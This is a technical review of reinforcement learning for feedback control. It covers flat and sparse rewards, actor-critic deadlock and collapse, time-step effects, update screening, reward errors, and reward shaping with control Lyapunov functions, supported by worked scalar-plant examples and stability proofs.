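When every action earns the same return c, the policy-gradient updates cancel on average because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If c is zero, every sampled term is also zero. If the reward is −1 per step, the sampled terms are nonzero and point in random directions, so the parameters drift randomly. Subtracting the average return (a *baseline*) removes this noise but adds no information about the target.

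A policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution can usually reach the rewarded region by chance, so its gradient is tiny rather than zero. For example, suppose the scalar plant next x = 2x + u runs for one step from x = 1, and the reward is 1 if the next x is within 0.15 of zero and 0 otherwise. The policy draws u from a normal distribution with mean −kx and standard deviation 0.5. At k = 0, it earns the reward about once in 10,000 episodes. The true gradient favours a larger k, but 1,000 episodes all miss with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. The other 10% of batches usually contain a single hit, which makes the estimate about ten times too large.

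At k = 1, by contrast, the same policy hits the target in 3.4% of episodes, or about 34 times in a batch of 1,000, so a better starting policy or wider exploration helps a great deal here. Discount annealing would not help, because a flat reward stays flat under any discount factor.

### An actor and a critic that both stop changing

One might expect learning to take off once the learner has found the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, showed that it can fail even then. DDPG's actor is deterministic, which means that it outputs a single action π(s) in each state. The update moves the actor's parameters in proportion to

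(change in π(s) per change in the parameters) × (slope of Q(s, a) in a, at a = π(s)).

The actor therefore improves only if the critic's estimate slopes at the exact action that the actor now chooses.

In their simple test problem, a point starts at position 0 and moves up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any move to the left of 0 earns the reward and ends the episode. With DDPG's usual exploration noise, 94% of training runs succeeded. Replacing 10% of the actions with random ones raised the success rate to about 99% of 10,000 runs after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor had converged on moving right by 0.1 in every state.

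Random actions kept producing the reward in the failed runs, and training on a failed 50-step episode sampled more than five rewarded transitions on average. The runs still failed because the critic learned a Q function that is flat around the actor's action. If the actor always moves right, an action earns the reward only if it crosses 0 immediately, so Q(s, a) is positive when s + a is below 0 and zero everywhere else. The slope at a = 0.1 is therefore zero, and the actor does not change. The critic does not change either, because its target for every unrewarded action is γQ(s′, 0.1), which is zero and matches its current estimate.

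To test whether better data would break this deadlock, Matheron's team switched the data-collecting policy to the optimal one after 20,000 steps. Runs that were already stuck stayed stuck. How early a run found the reward mattered much more. All the runs that found it within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps. Training also changes the actor before it finds a reward. Even in a version of the problem with no rewards, training soon drove the actor to one of its two limits.

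The 1% failure rate on the toy problem is small, but Matheron and colleagues' argument applies to any deterministic plant where the reward comes only at the end of the task. The value then depends on how many steps are needed to reach the reward. Because that number is an integer, the value is constant over regions of actions. They note that a neural-network critic cannot represent a perfect step, which sometimes leaves enough slope for the actor to escape.

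A stochastic policy that learns from sampled returns does not need a slope in Q. In the toy problem, a policy with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 moves left about 16% of the time. Only those actions earn a reward, so the update shifts the mean left. This works only while the policy stays broad. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the policy would move left less than once in a million steps. SAC's actor is also stochastic, but its standard update follows the critic's slope at the sampled actions, so a perfectly flat critic would stall it as well. Its randomness bonus makes some of its actions more likely to fall where a learned critic has a slope.

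Replay may have helped SAC on the two-armed robot, but it does not end the deadlock. The buffer already contains the successes and the critic has already fitted them, so replaying them changes nothing.

### The same problem with one penalty per step

A reward of −1 per step until the task is done looks less sparse, and its best policy finishes as fast as possible. Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025), in *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it with TD3 to move the atoms of a disturbed crystal back to a stable arrangement. An episode ended when the largest force on any atom fell below a threshold. If finishing takes n steps after a given action, with no penalty on the final one, the return has the form

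−(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about −9.6 if the atoms take 10 steps to come to rest and −10.5 if they take 11. An action that brings the atoms closer to rest without reducing the number of steps has the same value as one that makes no progress.

The step penalty measured what Trukhan and colleagues wanted to minimise, but training on it did not reduce the number of steps compared with force-based rewards. They attribute this partly to Matheron's deadlock, though they did not test that explanation directly. They next trained on a smoother force-based reward, then switched to the step penalty while gradually tightening the threshold. This performed comparably to conjugate gradients, a classical optimiser, on a single crystal structure, but the switch did not reliably help on a mixed set of structures.

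### Losing a policy that was already good

A learner can also find a useful policy and then move into a region where the reward is flat. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied this in a simulated auction in *Zero Collapse*. The learner bids five times per episode against a rival who always bids 5. It wins if it bids higher, but it has to pay its bid, and the reward for winning arrives at the end of the episode. The most profitable bid is therefore just above 5, while bids below 5 earn nothing. If an update moves most of the bids below 5, REINFORCE receives almost only zero returns, which give it little information for raising the bids again.

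Some control tasks have the same structure as this problem, which is not itself a control task. A robot joint with static friction does not move until the torque exceeds some threshold, and torque beyond that threshold wastes energy. The best torque is therefore just above the threshold, where slightly less torque would not move the joint.

Kumar's team started the policy at an average bid of 10, where it always won, so that they could tell collapse apart from failure to find the reward. They compared REINFORCE with an actor-critic whose critic estimates V from the Bellman equation (a *temporal-difference* critic). At one learning rate, all three actor-critic runs improved substantially, then dropped to nearly zero and stayed there until training ended. The collapse came sooner when the learning rate was ten times higher. At a rate ten times lower, the runs didn't collapse during 500 rounds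 of training, but they learned so slowly that they may not have reached the dangerous region.

They tried two main remedies. The first scales each update so that the parameters can move only a limited distance. The second changes the network's output from a function with a sharp corner (ReLU) to a smooth one (softplus). Counting over all the learning rates or step limits in their grids gives:

| Training method | REINFORCE runs that collapsed | Actor-critic runs that collapsed |
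|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | 10 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Smooth output | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 |
| Limited updates | 0 of 18 | 2 of 9 |
| Both remedies | 0 of 18 | 5 of 9 |

The first row makes REINFORCE look better than it was, because the eight runs that did not collapse never reached a high reward. Similarly, six of the nine actor-critic runs with a smooth output learned very little. In a longer test at ten times the rate, all three actor-critic runs with that output collapsed. The runs in the bottom row used larger step limits, so they do not show that the remedies interfere with each other. Both remedies worked well for REINFORCE, but with the actor-critic they often only delayed the collapse.

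To find the reason, Kumar and colleagues examined one critic shortly before a collapse, with two auctions left in the episode. A losing bid was actually worth about 10, because the policy could still win the last auction, and a bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates implied values of about 0 and −5. They included the cost of winning but almost none of the future reward, so they ranked the two bids in the wrong order. Limiting the size of an update does not help much if the update points the wrong way. This evidence comes from one checkpoint in one run, so it does not establish that the same error caused the other collapses.

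Adding a baseline made REINFORCE steadier with the smooth output at one higher learning rate, but did not prevent collapse with the original output. The experiments did not include PPO, whose clipping also discourages large policy changes.

### Actions that last too short a time to matter

In the auction, the critic had to rank two actions whose values differed by a third. In a fast control loop the differences can be far smaller. Suppose each action lasts for a time δt and the reward accrues at a rate r(s, a). An action moves the state by an amount proportional to δt and earns r(s, a)δt before the policy takes over again. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that for smooth plants and value functions

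Q(s, a) = V(s) + (a term proportional to δt).

As δt shrinks, the values of all actions in a state approach the same number, V(s).

For example, suppose x grows by a factor of 2.7 per second without control, the input u adds to its rate of change, and the cost accrues at x² + u² per second. The best policy is u = −2.41x, with a total cost of 2.41 from x = 1. Setting u = 0 for one interval of δt seconds and then following the best policy adds about 5.8 × δt to this cost. At 100 actions per second that is 0.058, or 2.4% of the total, and at 1,000 actions per second it is 0.24%. A critic whose errors vary by 1% from action to action can rank u = 0 below the best action at 100 actions per second but not at 1,000. Multiplying the reward by a constant does not help, because the errors that matter are relative.

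This problem is separate from the shorter horizon that a fixed γ gives a fast loop. Tallec and colleagues adjusted γ to keep the horizon constant in seconds, and DDPG still collapsed at small time steps. They instead learned V and the rescaled advantage (Q − V)/δt separately. The latter stays large enough to learn from as δt shrinks, and their algorithm performed similarly over a wide range of time steps.

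Exploration also needs an adjustment, because independent random inputs largely cancel when the controller draws a new one 1,000 times a second. In the example, reducing δt from 0.1 to 0.001 seconds makes the random motion accumulated over one second about ten times smaller. Tallec's team therefore used noise that changes gradually.

Tallec and colleagues left PPO out of their study. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues tested a PPO-based controller on a pendulum at time intervals of 0.1, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 seconds. They report that it was sensitive to the interval and failed to reach equilibrium, while controllers trained with Lyapunov functions settled at all four. This result is consistent with Tallec's theorem but does not isolate the effect it describes, because the methods also differed in other ways. The PPO controller learned from a hand-designed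 reward against an adversary that disturbed the plant.

### Penalties that drown out the rest of the reward

A designer may respond to a weak reward by adding large penalties. This can weaken the signal further, because most critics learn by minimising the squared difference

[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, π(s′)))]².

The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so one target that is off by 10,000 contributes as much to the critic's gradient as 10,000 targets that are each off by 1. Suppose the critic cannot yet distinguish 100 similar situations, of which 99 have a target of −1 and one, a crash, has a target of −10,000. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average, about −101. This is off by 100 for every situation that did not end in a crash, and the Bellman update passes the error on to the states that lead to these situations. If the values of two ordinary actions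 differ by only 0.5, the critic is unlikely to rank them correctly.

Dividing all rewards by 10,000 makes the numbers easier for a network to handle but shrinks the useful difference to 0.00005. The ratio between the penalty and the useful differences has to change. Capping the penalty changes this ratio, and it greatly reduced critic error in Zhang and colleagues' velocity-penalty sweep. But a cap can also create a flat region, as the cap of 10 did on the scalar plant. A reasonable cap is therefore well above the penalties for ordinary motion and not far above the penalty for the failure the designer wants to prevent.

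### Testing each update before keeping it

*Reward profiling*, from Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, leaves the reward alone and screens the updates. After each policy-gradient update, the algorithm runs the old and new policies several times and compares their average returns. There are three versions:

- **Lookback** keeps the new policy only if it scores at least as well as the old one.
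- **Mixup** forms a weighted average of the old and new parameters and keeps it if it beats the old policy.
- **Three-Points** tests the old, new and mixed policies and keeps the best.

For Lookback, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no accepted update in T rounds lowers the true expected return by more than 2ε. This requires

E ≥ (B²/2ε²) ln(2T/δ)

test runs per policy, where B is the largest possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, B is 100. Allowing a loss of at most 2 over 1,000 updates with 95% confidence would then take about 53,000 test runs per policy at every update. The experiments used 5. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the bound assumes the worst case and that returns varied much less in practice, but the guarantee does not cover what they ran.

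They tested DDPG, PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that sets a hard limit on each policy change. Each method trained for 100,000 steps with five random seeds on eight simulated control tasks. The test runs counted towards the 100,000 steps and also served as training data. On average final return, Three-Points beat the unmodified algorithm on all eight tasks with DDPG, but on only three of eight with PPO and three of eight with TRPO. Some individual results were:

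| Task and algorithm | Unmodified | Lookback | Mixup | Three-Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot), DDPG | 141 | 279 | 412 | 378 |
| Humanoid, DDPG | −120 | 43 | 52 | 57 |
| Car racing, TRPO | −73 | −15 | 31 | 42 |
| Bipedal walker, TRPO | 105 | −35 | −18 | −28 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), TRPO | 1,196 | 857 | 647 | 724 |

Many differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, but the pattern makes sense. DDPG has no built-in limit on how much an update can change the policy, so screening adds a restriction it lacks. PPO and TRPO already restrict their updates, and rejecting more of them on the basis of five noisy runs can discard real progress. Ahmed's team describe the gains for TRPO on the bipedal walker as minimal, but all three versions turned a positive average return into a negative one. In a separate test of Three-Points with DDPG on the hopper, 50 to 100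 test runs gave the best balance. Learning was erratic with 10 or 20 runs and slow with 200.

Screening can reject an update that would replace a good policy with a worse one, so it might protect against the kind of collapse Kumar's team observed. But it can't show how to improve a policy when the reward is flat. If the old and new policies each reach the target once in 10,000 runs, there is a 99.9% chance that five tests of each will all miss. The scores then tie, and Lookback accepts the new policy whatever it is. A few runs also won't reveal that a policy lets the plant diverge when it starts in a rare state.

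### When an error in the reward speeds up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewarding partial progress to compensate for a weak learning signal can backfire, and that lowering the reward for a mediocre outcome sometimes makes learning faster. They define an error as any difference between the reward used in training and the true reward, and classify errors by their effect on policy-gradient training.

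| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad outcome gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because the maximum moves |
| A bad outcome gets a middling reward and is initially likelier than the best one | Harmful, because learning can stall there |
| An outcome gets a wrong reward that is still below the initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best outcome |
| An outcome that the initial policy almost never produces gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a long time |
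| A mediocre outcome that is initially likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Can be beneficial |

The beneficial case comes from the way a softmax policy learns. Such a policy gives each outcome a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, the score of an outcome grows at the rate

probability of the outcome × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the best outcome has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre outcome's score then grows 89 times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces it more often. Once the policy produces little else, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best outcome has become even rarer, so learning almost stops. If the mediocre outcome instead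 gets a reward of −1, its score no longer rises and the policy moves straight towards the best outcome.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best outcome is rare enough at the start. The theorem assumes a single decision with finitely many outcomes, exact gradients and very small steps. It also assumes that one outcome is best, one is mediocre, and all the others are worse than the initial average. The outcomes share no features, so raising the score of one does not directly raise the score of another.

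The last assumption matters most for control. In a separate analysis, the team found that if the mediocre and best outcomes have similar features, moving towards the mediocre one need not obstruct progress to the best. If their features are opposed, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best outcome. A pendulum controller that gets within 10° of upright has usually learned much of what it needs to get within 1°, so rewarding the near miss is likely to help. A controller that has learned to hang motionless to save energy has learned little about swinging up, and a middling reward for hanging there could keep it from learning to. It is not always obvious in advance which case applies, since removing the two-armed robot's incentive to hover made learning harder.

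Shang's team also tested partial credit on a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied each constraint about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with very unequal constraints where only partial credit succeeded.

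An all-or-nothing reward can work only if the initial policy sometimes succeeds. The theorem's exact gradients include every outcome, however rare, but a real learner can use only the outcomes it has sampled. If the policy succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, about 90% of 1,000-episode batches will contain no successes, and without a reward for near misses, the learner can't learn anything from those batches.

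## Putting a Lyapunov function into the reward

Rewarding partial progress can speed up learning or cause it to get stuck, depending on what the designer counts as progress. In control theory, progress can be defined as a decrease in a Lyapunov function. A policy that decreases this function in every state other than the equilibrium is guaranteed to stabilise the system, but such a function can be hard to find.

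A *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) W is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and in every state except the target some available action lowers it:

min over u of [W(next x) − W(x)] < 0 for every x ≠ 0.

A Lyapunov function describes a plant under a particular controller, whereas a control Lyapunov function (CLF) W requires only that some action lowers W in every state except the equilibrium. If a policy always picks such an action, W becomes a Lyapunov function for the closed loop, and the policy asymptotically stabilises the plant. A CLF therefore reduces stability, a property of the whole future trajectory, to a test on the next step. For example, if a scalar plant moves from x to 2x + u, W = x² is a CLF because u = −2x takes it to zero, and a policy passes the test if |2x + u| < |x| for every x ≠ 0.

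A designer who knows the plant's dynamics and has a CLF doesn't need RL, because standard methods can derive a stabilising controller from them. Westenbroek and colleagues address the case where the model is only approximate, so the designer can't be sure which actions lower W on the real plant, or even that W is a CLF for it.

### The reshaped cost

Their method adds the change in W to the stage cost ℓ of each step:

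ℓ(x, u) + W(next x) − W(x).

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −W and the γ left out, so it includes an extra cost of (1 − γ)W(next x), which can change the best policy. Over a whole run from x₀, the discounted total is

−W(x₀) + (1 − γ)[W(x₁) + γW(x₂) + γ²W(x₃) + …] + the original discounted cost.

The policy can't affect the first term. The second is a weighted average of W over all future states, and it penalises the policy for staying where W is high. At γ = 1 this penalty vanishes and the best policy is unchanged, so W serves only as a first guess at the value function. At γ = 0 the whole penalty falls on the next state. The reshaped cost can therefore restore stability when discounting has made the best policy unstable.

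On the scalar plant with stage cost x² + u² and γ = 0, the original best policy is u = 0, and x doubles at every step. With W = wx², the best policy minimises u² + w(2x + u)², which gives

next x = 2x/(1 + w).

With W = 5x², x shrinks to a third of its value at each step, and any weight w above 1 stabilises the plant. The table shows the factor by which the best policy multiplies x at other discount factors.

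| γ | No W | W = 0.5x² | W = 2x² | W = 5x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Every positive multiple of x² is a control Lyapunov function for this plant, but 0.5x² is too small to outweigh the penalty on the input at γ = 0. It still lowers the discount factor needed for stability from 1/3 to 0.2.

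### The stability theorem

Westenbroek and colleagues prove that their stability condition for ordinary costs, C + δ < 1/(1 − γ), also works for the reshaped cost. As before, C and δ bound the optimal value and the policy's optimality gap as multiples of Q(x), the part of the stage cost that depends only on the state, but the value and the gap now come from the reshaped cost. The proof uses W + γṼ as the Lyapunov function, where Ṽ is the policy's reshaped value. From one step to the next this sum changes by

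(1 − γ)Ṽ(x) − ℓ,

which the condition makes negative. For an ordinary cost C is at least 1, but here it can be zero or negative, because a step that lowers W enough has a negative cost.

Lemma 1 in the paper shows that C is never positive if, in every state, some action lowers W by at least the stage cost of that step. The optimal policy then stabilises the plant at any discount factor, including zero.

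On the scalar plant, the lemma requires w² − 4w − 1 ≥ 0, so w must be at least 2 + √5, or about 4.236, which is much stricter than the true threshold of 1. The optimal undiscounted cost, 4.236x², has the same coefficient because if each step lowers W by at least its stage cost, W must start out at least as large as the total cost of the run. A designer who can write down such a W has in effect already found a controller with a finite undiscounted cost.

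A W that satisfies the lemma also allows larger learning errors. With W = 5x², the permitted δ on the scalar plant rises from 5.84 to 10.75 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, where the original cost was useless, any gain between about 1.14 and 2.19 satisfies the condition.

There is a precedent in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly uses a model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead and applies the first action of each plan. Without a cost on the last planned state, the controller may need a very long plan to stabilise the system. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that with a valid CLF as that cost, roughly any plan length is enough. In RL, 1/(1 − γ) plays nearly the same role as the plan length.

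### Minutes of data on real robots

Westenbroek's team used the reshaped cost mainly to improve existing controllers, with SAC as the learning algorithm. On the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, a model-based controller with badly tuned gains tracked the commanded speed poorly. The team designed W from a simplified linear model and trained a small network to correct the controller's accelerations. With γ = 0, the learner only had to predict the immediate cost and change in W. Training on five minutes of data from the robot, collected in 30 runs of 10 seconds, greatly improved the tracking. In a second test, the robot carried an unmodelled load of a third of its mass, and training on one minute of data cut the tracking error by about two thirds.

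Designing W by hand is hard for a cartpole that must swing its pole up from hanging, so the team trained a policy in simulation with an ordinary cost and γ = 0.999, and used the critic's estimate of the remaining cost as W. The simulated policy failed on the real machine. After one 10-second run of training with the reshaped cost and γ = 0, a corrected policy could swing the pole up, though it moved jerkily near the top and failed from some starting positions. After a second run it worked consistently and recovered from pushes. These 20 seconds of training on the machine do not include the roughly five hours of simulated experience used to learn W. The method still had to solve the long-horizon problem, but did so in simulation, where data are easier to collect.

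The simulated comparisons show how much data each cost needed to reach a similar level of performance, or, for the pendulum, a first stabilising policy:

| Simulated task | Reshaped cost | Standard cost |
|---|---|---|
| A1, speed tracking | about 2,000 steps | about 24,000 steps |
| A1, unknown load | about 22,000 steps | about 48,000 steps |
| Two-legged robot, every link twice as heavy as modelled | 40,000 steps | not reached in 1.2 million steps |
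| Pendulum, torque limit 20 | 5 epochs | 92 epochs |
| Pendulum, torque limit 4 | 198 epochs | 389 epochs |

A pendulum epoch is 500 steps. The team searched over discount factors for both costs, so the baselines were not simply badly tuned. For the loaded A1, the published caption gives γ = 0.99 for both costs, but Westenbroek's 2023 thesis, *Robust Machine Learning for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems*, gives γ = 0 for the reshaped cost.

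In the pendulum experiments, W saved less data when it suited the motor less well. W was designed for a motor with unlimited torque, so it favours swinging straight up. A weak motor can't do that and has to swing the pendulum back and forth first, which at times raises W. With a torque limit of 20, learning with W took about 5% as much data as learning without it. With a limit of 4, it took about 50% as much and needed a larger discount factor.

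None of these comparisons included potential-based shaping with the same W, so they don't separate the benefit of a good first guess from the benefit of changing the best policy. At γ = 0, changing the best policy must matter, because under potential-based shaping the best policy would still maximise only the current step's reward.

### CLF rewards for walking robots

Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025), in *CLF-RL*, train whole policies this way instead of correcting existing ones. Their robot, the Unitree G1, is a humanoid that has to follow a reference walking motion. Let η be the list of position and velocity errors relative to the reference. They define

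V = ηᵀPη,

where P comes from the Riccati equation for a much simpler plant, in which the controller sets the acceleration of each error directly. Two reward terms use V. One pays up to 10 per step for a small V, in proportion to exp(−V/σ), where σ sets the scale. The other subtracts up to 2 when V falls more slowly than a chosen rate λ, that is, when dV/dt + λV is positive.

The second term is included because an ordinary tracking reward is the same for two equally large errors, even if one is shrinking and the other is growing. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) applies the same pair of terms separately to the pelvis, the swinging foot and the joints. The paper notes that the robot can then earn some reward despite poor tracking, as long as it is moving towards the reference.

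Li and colleagues trained the CLF policy with PPO and compared it with one trained on a conventional hand-tuned reward. When they put extra mass in a backpack on the real robot, the CLF policy tracked the commanded speed as well as before. Under the conventional policy, the robot drifted off the course and hit a table when carrying an extra 3.55 kg. The robot also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors under the CLF policy without falling.

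The conventional reward didn't include a reference gait, so these tests don't show how much the Lyapunov terms contributed. The team's simulated comparison of policies trained with and without the decay term is a better test. Both followed the commanded speed reasonably well and reacted similarly to changes, but the decay term reduced the steady-state error. The effect is modest, and much of the robustness may come from the reference motion.

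Later work extends the method to running. *Chasing Stability* (2025) points out that V can jump when a foot hits the ground, so stability requires V to decrease fast enough between impacts to make up for the jumps. *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) builds a library of running motions from a single human recording, and its controller ran a G1 outdoors for hundreds of metres.

### What the 2026 analysis proves

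*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* asks whether the best policy under such rewards is stable. It assumes that V is a true CLF, bounded above and below by multiples of |x|², and that some permitted controller shrinks V by at least a fraction λ per step. It also assumes that an optimal policy exists and that its value function is finite and continuous. The basic stage cost is

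ℓ = βV(x) + ρ[V(next x) − V(x) + λV(x)]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the second term penalises only a decrease that is too slow. The proof takes three steps.

1. The known controller never incurs the penalty, and V shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − λ at each step. The optimal cost J(x) is therefore at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).
2. The stage cost is at least βV(x), so it is at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x).
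3. Substituting this into the Bellman equation J(x) = ℓ + γJ(next x) gives J(next x) ≤ (1 − λ)J(x).

For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the optimal cost therefore shrinks geometrically, as does the distance to the target when the state starts near it. In continuous time, J similarly falls at a rate of at least λ. To show that the state also converges exponentially, the theorem assumes that the closed-loop dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states move at similar velocities.

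The proof never uses the decay penalty, so it also holds with ρ = 0. Discounting does not destabilise the system because V itself is the stage cost and nothing penalises the input. If the designer adds an input penalty, stability can again depend on γ. For example, the scalar plant's cost x² + u² adds an input penalty to the CLF x², and the optimal policy stabilises the plant only for γ above 1/3.

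The decay penalty does matter there. With V = x² and γ = 0, adding it to x² + u² makes the best policy multiply x by the larger of 2/(1 + ρ) and √(1 − λ), so any ρ above 1 stabilises the plant.

Rewards in practice also include an input penalty, replace βV with the bounded term β(1 − exp(−V/σ²)), and cap the decay penalty. For this version the paper assumes that the known controller's input penalty is at most a constant c times V. It considers only states with V up to some limit v and proves exponential stability near the target if

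(1/γ) × [1 − (1 − γ(1 − λ)) × r] < 1, where r = exp(−v/σ²)/(1 + cσ²/β).

This is equivalent to γ > (1 − r)/(1 − r + rλ). With λ = 0.1 and no input penalty, γ must exceed 0.945 if v = σ² and 0.998 if v = 4σ². The exponential reward is almost flat far from the target, so covering a larger region requires a longer horizon. Like the basic proof, this one does not count any benefit from the decay penalty, so γ may not need to be this high.

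The paper also shows that if a bounded disturbance acts on the plant, the state still converges exponentially to a region around the target whose size depends on the disturbance. The same holds if a learned policy's action stays within a fixed distance of the optimal action, provided that the closed loop under the learned policy is Lipschitz. This is a form of practical stability. But the second result requires a bound on the action error in every relevant state, which a high average return doesn't guarantee.

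Numerical solutions for a *double integrator* (a mass whose acceleration the controller sets) and a cartpole stayed within the predicted bounds. A PPO policy for the double integrator did too, from 2,000 sampled starting states. A simulated G1 also converged from standing to a steady walk, although the theorems don't cover foot impacts or convergence to a repeating motion. The analysis doesn't account for PPO's random actions during training or the limits of what a neural network can represent.

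### Learning the function from demonstrations

When no model is available, a designer may still have recordings of an expert doing the task. Ganai, Hirayama and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Stabilization Control from Observations by Learning Lyapunov-like Proxy Models*, use recordings that contain states but no actions. They train a neural network V to minimise

V(0)² + max(0, −V(s)) + b[c + (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt]²

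over consecutive recorded states s and s′, a time Δt apart. The first two terms push V towards zero at the target and discourage negative values elsewhere. The last, with weight b, pushes V to fall at a constant rate c along the expert's path, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may fall at any rate. V then approximates c times the time the expert still needs to reach the target.

The constant rate keeps V consistent with what the plant can do. Ganai and colleagues give the example of a car following a path. If V requires very fast convergence, the car may go too fast to stabilise, and if V is too flat, the learner may steer too gently to reach the path.

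A second stage trains a policy with PPO. Its reward is a convex function of V, such as −log V, which rises steeply near the target, minus a penalty whenever V increases. The team tested this on an acrobot, a quadrotor, a car following a path, and one-legged and two-legged robots that had to stay standing. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the learned policies scored at least 0.85 on every task with every number of demonstrations tried. The comparison method, GAIfO, trains a second network to distinguish the learner's movements from the expert's and rewards the learner when its movements are misclassified as the expert's. GAIfO did little better than a random policy in some settings on the acrobot and the one-legged robot.

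The team also trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a small car. The car followed two paths more closely with the learned V than with GAIfO, with a plain quadratic V, or with a V trained only to satisfy the usual Lyapunov conditions. The plotted paths support this, but they come from one car at 0.3 metres per second.

The loss constrains V only at states in the recordings. If the learner reaches a state the expert never visited, V may decrease in a direction that leads away from the target, which is why the paper calls its function "Lyapunov-like". *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets a stronger guarantee by restricting the search to CLFs that come with an explicit stabilising controller. It proves convergence from every starting state, but the restriction leaves less freedom to fit the demonstrations.

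### When the Lyapunov function is wrong

One objection to all of these methods is that the designer must also specify W. Someone who couldn't write a good reward may not be able to write a good CLF either. Vernade and colleagues call constructing a Lyapunov function hard work that demands skill and experience, and note that much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades is about how to do it. *MARCH* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk across sparse footholds, acknowledges that its V is unlikely to be a true CLF but still uses it to guide training.

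The designer cannot simply check W either. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that certifying stability over a region requires reliable knowledge of the dynamics, which RL users often lack. Because W enters only through the reward, the policy can still violate the decrease condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the resulting safety as soft, and sensitive to the shaping weights and the discount factor.

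Westenbroek and colleagues reply that W, the first guess, doesn't have to be right, because learning can correct it. The Lyapunov function in their proof is W + γṼ, where γṼ is the learned correction. A larger γ gives the correction more weight, and at γ = 1 the best policy no longer depends on W.

Suppose a calibration error puts the minimum of W at x = 1 on the scalar plant, so that W = 5(x − 1)², while the stage cost is still x² + u². The best policy stabilises the plant in every case, but around the wrong point:

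| γ | Where x settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 |

The correction works here only because the original stage cost has its minimum in the right place. It also brings back the long horizon that W was meant to remove. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this trade-off for any guess at long-term value by splitting a policy's shortfall into a bias from relying on the guess and a regret from learning imperfectly. Shortening the horizon makes the regret easier to reduce with limited data but can increase the bias if the guess is bad.

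The designer therefore has to judge how good W is before choosing γ, with little theory to help. Westenbroek and colleagues define a threshold discount factor above which W is useful, but leave estimating it to future work. Their cartpole simulations show how hard it is to guess. With γ = 0, the value function from the original simulation still worked as W after they tripled the cart's mass and friction and made the pendulum 25% longer and heavier. When they instead halved the pendulum's length and mass, the method failed.

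## Making the critic certify stability

A policy trained with a Lyapunov term in the reward can still violate the decrease condition, and the violation may not show in the return. Several groups have therefore tried to build the stability test into the critic, so that it both guides learning and provides evidence that the closed loop is stable.

### A good return from an unstable loop

Suppose a controller lets a 1 mm position error grow by 1% per step. The error reaches about 7 mm by the end of a 200-step episode, but would reach about 21 m after 1,000 steps. If the stage cost is the squared error in metres, the total cost over the 200-step episode is 0.0026. A controller that always stays 4 mm from the target has a total cost of 0.0032 over the same episode, so the unstable controller scores better.

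Longer episodes would reveal that this controller is unstable, but an instability that grew more slowly would need even longer ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* makes the same point about cumulative cost in general, since stability is a property of the dynamics and a stable system may have a poor return.

### The Bellman equation has more than one solution

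A critic is more informative than a return because it predicts the cost from every state. If its predictions match the optimal undiscounted cost, and the stage cost penalises every deviation from the target state, the critic is a Lyapunov function. Checking that the critic satisfies the Bellman equation is not enough to confirm this match, because functions other than the optimal cost also satisfy the equation.

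On the scalar plant next x = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u² and no discounting, a critic of the form V = Px² satisfies the Bellman equation when

P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P), or equivalently P² − 4P − 1 = 0.

The two solutions are P = 2 + √5 and P = 2 − √5.

| | P = 2 + √5 | P = 2 − √5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost from x = 1 | 4.236 | −0.236 |
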